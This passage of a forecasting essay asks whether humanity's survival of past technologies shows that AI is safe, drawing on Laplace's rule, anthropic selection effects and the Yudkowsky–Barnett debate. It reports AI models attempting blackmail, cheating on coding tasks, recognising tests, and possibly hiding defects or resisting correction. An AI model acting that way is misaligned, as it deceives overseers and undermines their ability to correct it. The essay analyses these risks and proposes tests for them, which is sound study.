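Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and keeping control of it. They compare this with the industrial revolution, which also changed what most people meant by work. Theahura would answer that AI can manage other AIs. Defenders of the normal-technology view would then have to reply that people will choose to keep this work, even where AI could do it. Narayanan does want people to set clear boundaries instead of accepting that AI will do much of their work. That may be good advice, but the forecast then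 depends on what voters and employers decide, and the history of looms is very little help in predicting those decisions.

So theahura is right that the constant feature is central, but the dispute depends on what computing costs and where people insist on a human being, as well as on what AI can do. All three could change within twenty years.

### Verdict on new work

How strongly the past record supports the claim depends on how likely AI is to take over the new tasks within the period. In the invented example about jobs, one forecaster ended with 80% on the plain pattern and 20% on the new-tasks rival, and the other with the reverse. Both forecasters assumed that AI could do the new tasks as well and as cheaply as people. The table shows what they should predict if that assumption is uncertain.

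| Chance that AI can do the new tasks as well and as cheaply | First forecaster's probability of enough new work | Second forecaster's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 85% |
| 50% | 84% | 66% |
| 100% | 78% | 42% |

When the chance is low, the two forecasts nearly agree, and the past record is a good guide whichever pattern is right. As the chance rises, the forecasts depend more on the initial odds.

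A forecaster can therefore project new work over the next few years, perhaps until 2030, in occupations where AI still can't do the tasks, costs too much, or isn't allowed to work alone. Nursing and construction seem safer examples than bookkeeping. The forecaster shouldn't expect the new jobs to go to the people who lost the old ones, or to appear in the same industries. They also shouldn't project that there will be enough new work over the full twenty years unless they have a separate reason to think people will keep an advantage in enough tasks for that long.

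Forecasters should abandon the projection if they see employers giving new tasks to AI from the start. To check for this, researchers could, for example, track the AI-related roles that have grown since 2022. If the work in those roles keeps increasing while the number of people doing it falls, new tasks are no longer leading to new jobs as they used to. This could show up in a few occupations years before it affects the share of all adults with a job, so a government that waits for the national figure will have less time to respond.

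## Worked judgement: does past survival show that AI is safe?

Forecasters have to judge the survival claim before they see how it turns out, because if they are wrong, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake. By contrast, a government that notices too late that new jobs have stopped appearing can still pay for retraining.

This claim's record looks better than those of the other two, because no technology has ended civilization. But the record is perfect only if "civilization" means organized society worldwide, and for most of history no technology reached far enough to threaten that. The Aztec and Inca empires both fell after Europeans arrived with ocean-going ships and guns, and with smallpox.

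*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) gives a better argument for the claim than a bare count of technologies, one that explains why the record has been so good. People build an early version of a technology, find out what goes wrong when they use it, and fix the problem in the next version. Cars, planes and electricity all became much safer this way. On this argument, civilization has survived past technologies because people corrected each one's faults before those faults could destroy it, and people can do the same with AI.

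### What 200 safe technologies would show

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a short record. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With 200 technologies and no civilization-ending outcome, the chance for the next technology is 1/202, or about 0.5%.

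The rule assumes that every technology has the same unknown chance *p* of ending civilization, and that all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally probable before anyone looks at the record. The chance of surviving *n* technologies is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging *p* with those weights gives

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

The answer depends heavily on what the forecaster counts. The first two case counts in this table are made up, and the third is the number of entries in Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list.

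| What counts as one technology | Past cases | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| A single invention, such as the air brake | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| A broad technology, such as the railway | 200 | 0.5% |
| A general-purpose technology | 24 | 3.8% |
| A technology that could plausibly kill most people, such as nuclear weapons or engineered germs | 2 | 25% |

Laplace's rule starts at 50% when there are no cases, and the two cases in the last row are too few to move the estimate far. The row is therefore not evidence that AI has a one in four chance of ending civilization.

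The first row is also misleading, because it divides past technologies into many inventions but counts AI as one. If the railway counts as fifty inventions, AI should probably count as about fifty too. After *n* safe inventions, the chance that at least one of the next *m* ends civilization is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). For 10,000 past inventions and 50 new ones, that is 50/10,051, or about 0.5% again, so a finer count makes AI look safer only if it isn't applied to AI as well.

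The starting assumption also matters. Nobody would have given the first stone axe a 50% chance of ending civilization. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1 in 1,000 instead, and holds that view as firmly as if they had already seen about a thousand safe technologies. After the 200 real ones, their estimate falls only to 1 in 1,200. The record is good evidence against a high risk from each technology, but it does little to distinguish a low risk from a very low one.

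Under Laplace's rule, the umbrella and the hydrogen bomb also count as one safe case each. Yudkowsky (2016), replying to the economist Bryan Caplan, agrees that things have gone well for humanity so far, but asks what would have happened if Vasili Arkhipov had been more hot-tempered. Arkhipov was a Soviet naval officer who, by most accounts, refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. A forecaster who only counts outcomes scores 1962 the same as a year without any danger.

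Survival is much better evidence when the risk stays the same. Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* gives the example of natural dangers such as asteroids, which have threatened humanity at a roughly constant level for at least 200,000 years. If they had carried a 1 in 20,000 risk of extinction each year, the chance of lasting this long would have been about 1 in 22,000. We can project that record onto next year because asteroids change little from one year to the next. Nobody has a similar reason to think that each new technology is about as dangerous as the one before.

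### Christiano on "society has survived so far"

In *Induction*, Christiano (2013) examined two arguments with the same structure. The first is that an ambitious project will probably fail because no one has done it before. The second is that there is no reason to expect a new technology to cause a catastrophe, because society has survived for many years without one.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted rules for deciding who is right in such arguments. He thought people are good at coming up with hypotheses but unreliable at judging them, so his rules only compare hypotheses that somebody has already proposed.

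The sceptic's hypothesis, "This is unlikely to happen in any particular year", has an advantage in both arguments. It explains the record and is fairly simple, as long as the event has a short description. Christiano's framework gives simple generalizations higher starting odds, as do the simplicity priors that computer scientists use, so the doomsayer has to answer the sceptic's argument.

The doomsayer may reply that the catastrophe was not technologically feasible until now. If so, past survival is unsurprising, and we don't need a general rule about catastrophes to explain it. Similarly, the absence of plane crashes before planes existed was not evidence that planes were safe.

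This reply removes support for the sceptic's hypothesis but doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. It also works only where it is true. It seems true of nearly all the 200 technologies; a power loom, for example, could not have been used to end civilization. It isn't true of nuclear weapons, so about eighty years without a nuclear war between major powers still give the hypothesis some support.

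### Making concepts earn their complexity

A doomsayer could say "not feasible until now" about anything, so the two sides need a way to judge whether the category behind the reply is a good one. Christiano gives the example of a future war. Extinction looks very unlikely if we count it among all wars, but if we count it only among wars between nuclear powers, we have almost no record to use. A war today is clearly more dangerous than one in 1500, but older wars still provide some evidence.

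Christiano proposes that people argue about the concept instead of the class. If two people disagree about which of two hypotheses is simpler, one of them must find at least one concept simple that the other finds complicated. They should ask whether that concept explains enough to be worth defining. For example, someone who knew only logic and mathematics would find "want" very hard to define, but the definition would be worth the effort because it helps to predict so much of what people do. Christiano doesn't expect anyone to do this for every word, since people who first had to prove that "human" is a useful category would never get to the argument.

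The disputed concept, "having aims of its own", explains a good deal outside AI. An embezzler is harder to stop than a leaking pipe because the embezzler hides the evidence, and rats get through barriers that keep out rain. The concept "technology" explains very little about how much harm something can do. So the doomsayer's concept seems to explain enough to justify its complexity, but this leaves open whether AI has aims of its own.

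This is better than reference class tennis because each side has to show what its concept explains. But there is no agreed way to weigh how much a concept explains against how complicated it is, so the two sides could still disagree.

### The feature that no past technology had

The technologies humanity has survived so far all lacked the ability to pursue aims of their own. A badly built dam may burst, but it can't deliberately hide its defects to pass an inspection.

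Under the later version of Jackson's condition, a forecaster who projects survival onto AI needs a reason to think that civilization would also have survived if earlier technologies had had aims. That seems likely for umbrellas, but it is much less clear for nuclear missiles that could decide for themselves when to launch.

Yudkowsky compares the past record to billiard balls that were all drawn from one barrel, the one in which human brains did all the thinking. What people learned about that barrel may not be true of another. In *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a later parable, Yudkowsky imagines a spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme who tells people to ignore theory and look at the fact that everyone who invested got back 144% of their money two years later. A Ponzi scheme pays old investors with new investors' money, so its record is perfect until too few new people join.

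Yudkowsky also argues that a deep generalization should override a surface one. If astronomers saw a giant asteroid heading for Earth, the long rise in living standards would be no reason to expect it to miss. His deep generalization about AI is that an intelligent system can have almost any goal, and almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid interference. If AI also becomes much more capable than people, possibly very fast, he expects disaster by default.

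The asteroid example is persuasive because people have tested the law of gravity on a great many objects. Nobody has tested Yudkowsky's generalization nearly as well, and he accepts that it won't seem as clear to many other people. It may still be true, but even a generalization about causes needs evidence before it can override the record.

Some of the evidence comes from existing systems. In the online appendix to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list cases such as Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare, and that it is human rather than alien. The second point matters less for the survival claim, because human behaviour such as embezzlement can also serve ends that nobody assigned. The important question is whether AI systems act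 for such ends. These cases are some evidence that they occasionally do already, but not that any system has a lasting aim it would pursue against everyone's resistance.

### Were past failures local, slow and correctable?

Barnett and colleagues explain the record of survival by how past technologies failed. These failures were usually local, slow or correctable, and often all three. A boiler explosion destroyed one factory. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer affected the whole planet, but slowly enough for governments to restrict them. If AI's failures share these features, the pattern of survival could extend to AI.

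AI failures can be widespread, because many copies of one model can share a fault. Ordinary software already has this problem. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world in a single morning. Technicians could still correct the failure, because a crashed computer doesn't resist repair.

Most of the disagreement is about whether people could correct a very capable AI. Yudkowsky compares this to updating the software on a probe on its way to Neptune, which engineers can do only if the antenna that receives updates still works. Similarly, if the fault is in whatever makes an AI accept correction, its developers may be unable to fix it. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it could. Engineers can test their methods only before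 the gap, but the methods have to work after it.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is sharp. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off, but much too weak to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through many such stages, in which people can see problems and correct them. They add that OpenAI's language models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, observed what went wrong and fixed it.

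Past survival is good evidence about faults that appear in weak systems, but weaker evidence about faults that appear only when a system is strong enough to gain from them. A bank can't learn whether a clerk would steal from an open vault by watching the clerk at a guarded counter. Gradual progress gives people more chances to see such faults, but only if intermediate systems show them.

If a model can recognize when it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in *Import AI 431* (2025) that signs of situational awareness had jumped in the company's model Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes seemed to act as though it was aware of being a tool.

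Correction has worked for AI so far, but two of the three facts that made past failures survivable may not hold for AI, and the evidence for the third comes from systems that people could still overpower. A back-test can't settle whether AI failures will remain survivable, because the survival claim would have passed in every year up to now whether or not a catastrophe is coming.

### What survivors can observe

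Another reason to be careful with a perfect record of survival is that nobody could have observed any other kind. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, applies this to disasters that could destroy a planet. However common such disasters are, observers will always find that their own species has survived so far, so the billions of years that life on Earth has lasted don't show that they are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore estimate the risk from the ages of planets. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, so Earth's fairly late formation suggests that they are not. Nobody has similar data on other civilizations from which to estimate the risk from technology.

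*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) describes the effect with a simple model. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe happens, and *Q* the chance that humans survive it or still evolve after it. Among the histories that contain human observers, the proportion with a catastrophe in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, observers find a catastrophe in only about 9% of these histories. If *Q* is zero, they never find one, even if *P* is 99%. If everyone survives, so that *Q* is 1, they find catastrophes at the true rate. The record is therefore less informative about extinction than about lesser disasters.

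Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom named this effect in a 2010 paper, which is listed in the EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow*. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the effect does not bias estimates of catastrophic risk. An example from the philosopher John Leslie shows why someone might think so. A prisoner faces fifty marksmen, hears them fire, and finds he is still alive. He could not have observed his own death, but he has good reason to think they meant to miss.

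The same reasoning applies to technologies. If each one has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving 200 of them is 82%. If each has a 5% chance, the chance of surviving all 200 is about 1 in 28,500. The ordinary calculation compares these two probabilities and treats survival as strong evidence against the 5% figure. But if we take survival for granted, because nobody could have observed anything else, it is no evidence either way. The ordinary calculation seems right for a single civilization, but philosophers still disagree.

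A forecaster can partly avoid this dispute by looking at disasters that leave many survivors. If technologies often came close to ending civilization, we should expect more of them to have killed a large share of humanity. Few seem to have done so, though the ships that took smallpox to the Americas probably count. This is some reassurance about past technologies.

The selection effect also weakens the argument from failed prophecies. *Memetic Judo #1* points out that a prediction of extinction can come true only once, so anyone who looks back on such predictions will find that they were all wrong.

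### The charge that "AI is different" cannot be tested

Most of the replies to the survival claim rely on a difference between AI and everything before it. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, objects that people who fear AI can use this reply against any comparison at all, and gives three examples:

| Argument from experience | Reply that AI is different |
|---|---|
| People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so they can control AI | Enslaved people had human goals and limited power |
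| Neither humans nor chimpanzees single-mindedly maximize anything, so AI needn't either | A sufficiently intelligent system would find something to maximize, in ways we can't foresee |
| AI does not improve itself quickly now, because chips are scarce | A more capable system would get around the shortage |

In each case, someone rejects the comparison by imagining a system so powerful that the comparison no longer holds. Nobody has observed such a system, so evidence about the past doesn't apply to it, and good behaviour by present systems doesn't refute the premise. AgentMa calls the premise of such a system "self-sealing", and thinks this explains why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at 0.01 or at 0.5.

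AgentMa adds that arguments of this kind have predicted the world badly. Historians have full archives and still disagree about what ended slavery, so people who try to predict an unprecedented system by argument alone should do even worse.

Barnett and colleagues criticize Yudkowsky and Soares on similar grounds. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, and afterwards said that their theory had been compatible with these models all along.

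This charge is justified against anyone who answers each new comparison between AI and a past technology by pointing to a new difference. Such a person has no more evidence than someone who predicts that emeralds found after a certain date will be blue, then postpones the date whenever a green one is found.

Some of AgentMa's supporting arguments are weaker. People with different starting odds will disagree whenever the shared evidence fits both hypotheses, so a wide spread of estimates doesn't show that a premise is untestable. It is also sometimes possible to predict the future without being able to explain the past. For example, doctors may disagree about which of a patient's habits caused a heart attack but agree that the patient is in danger of another.

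In a comment on *But AI is Different*, Luci, a self-described autonomous AI agent, replied that putting an unprecedented system into a reference class is just as uncertain as taking it out of one. The claim that past survival shows AI is safe is also hard to test, because the event that would refute it might leave nobody to record the result.

Someone who says that AI is different can answer the charge by naming the relevant feature in advance and saying what observation would count against its importance. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* partly does this. It names recursive self-improvement as the feature and says it should begin in two to ten years. If ten years pass without it, the prediction is wrong. The next table suggests tests for the differences that matter most for survival.

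| Claimed difference | What would count against its importance | What would count in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| AI can pursue aims of its own | More capable systems keep to their assigned tasks at least as well as weaker ones, even when breaking the rules would help | More capable systems hide what they do or resist correction more often |
| AI can recognize tests | Systems behave the same in tests as in real use that people secretly check | Systems behave worse when they think nobody is checking |
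| Corrections stop working as AI gets stronger | Corrections developed on weak models still work on several stronger generations | Faults that developers had fixed return in stronger models |

Defenders of the survival claim should accept the same tests. If people correct faults in AI as they did in cars, the results should mostly fall in the middle column. No tests can be conclusive about systems stronger than those tested, but both sides would have to change their estimates as the results came in.

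### Combining the two estimates

Until those results exist, a forecaster has to allow for both possibilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a weight of 0.6 to the view that AI is like past technologies in the ways that matter, and uses Laplace's figure of about 0.005 for that case. They give the remaining 0.4 to the view that the record doesn't carry over, and estimate the risk in that case at 0.1. The combined risk is

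0.6 × 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.043.

About 93% of this comes from the second term. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| 2,000 safe technologies instead of 200 | 4.0% |
| Weight on "the record doesn't carry over" falls from 0.4 to 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Risk if the record doesn't carry over falls from 0.1 to 0.01 | 0.7% |
| Risk if the record doesn't carry over rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | 12.3% |

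Ten times as many safe technologies would hardly change the answer. Christiano warned that people need much more care with induction when they want to be over 99% confident, and this calculation shows why. To put the risk below 1% with the other numbers unchanged, the forecaster would have to give a weight of less than about 5% to the possibility that the record doesn't carry over to AI. The record can't justify such a low weight, because it would look the same whether or not it carried over.

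A forecaster can still project survival onto a new battery or a faster train, because these have no aims and fail in familiar ways. But a forecaster who calls AI safe because 200 past technologies were safe has estimated only the 0.005. Estimating the 0.4 and the 0.1 requires evidence about AI systems themselves, including how they behave when they think nobody is checking and whether old corrections still work on new models.
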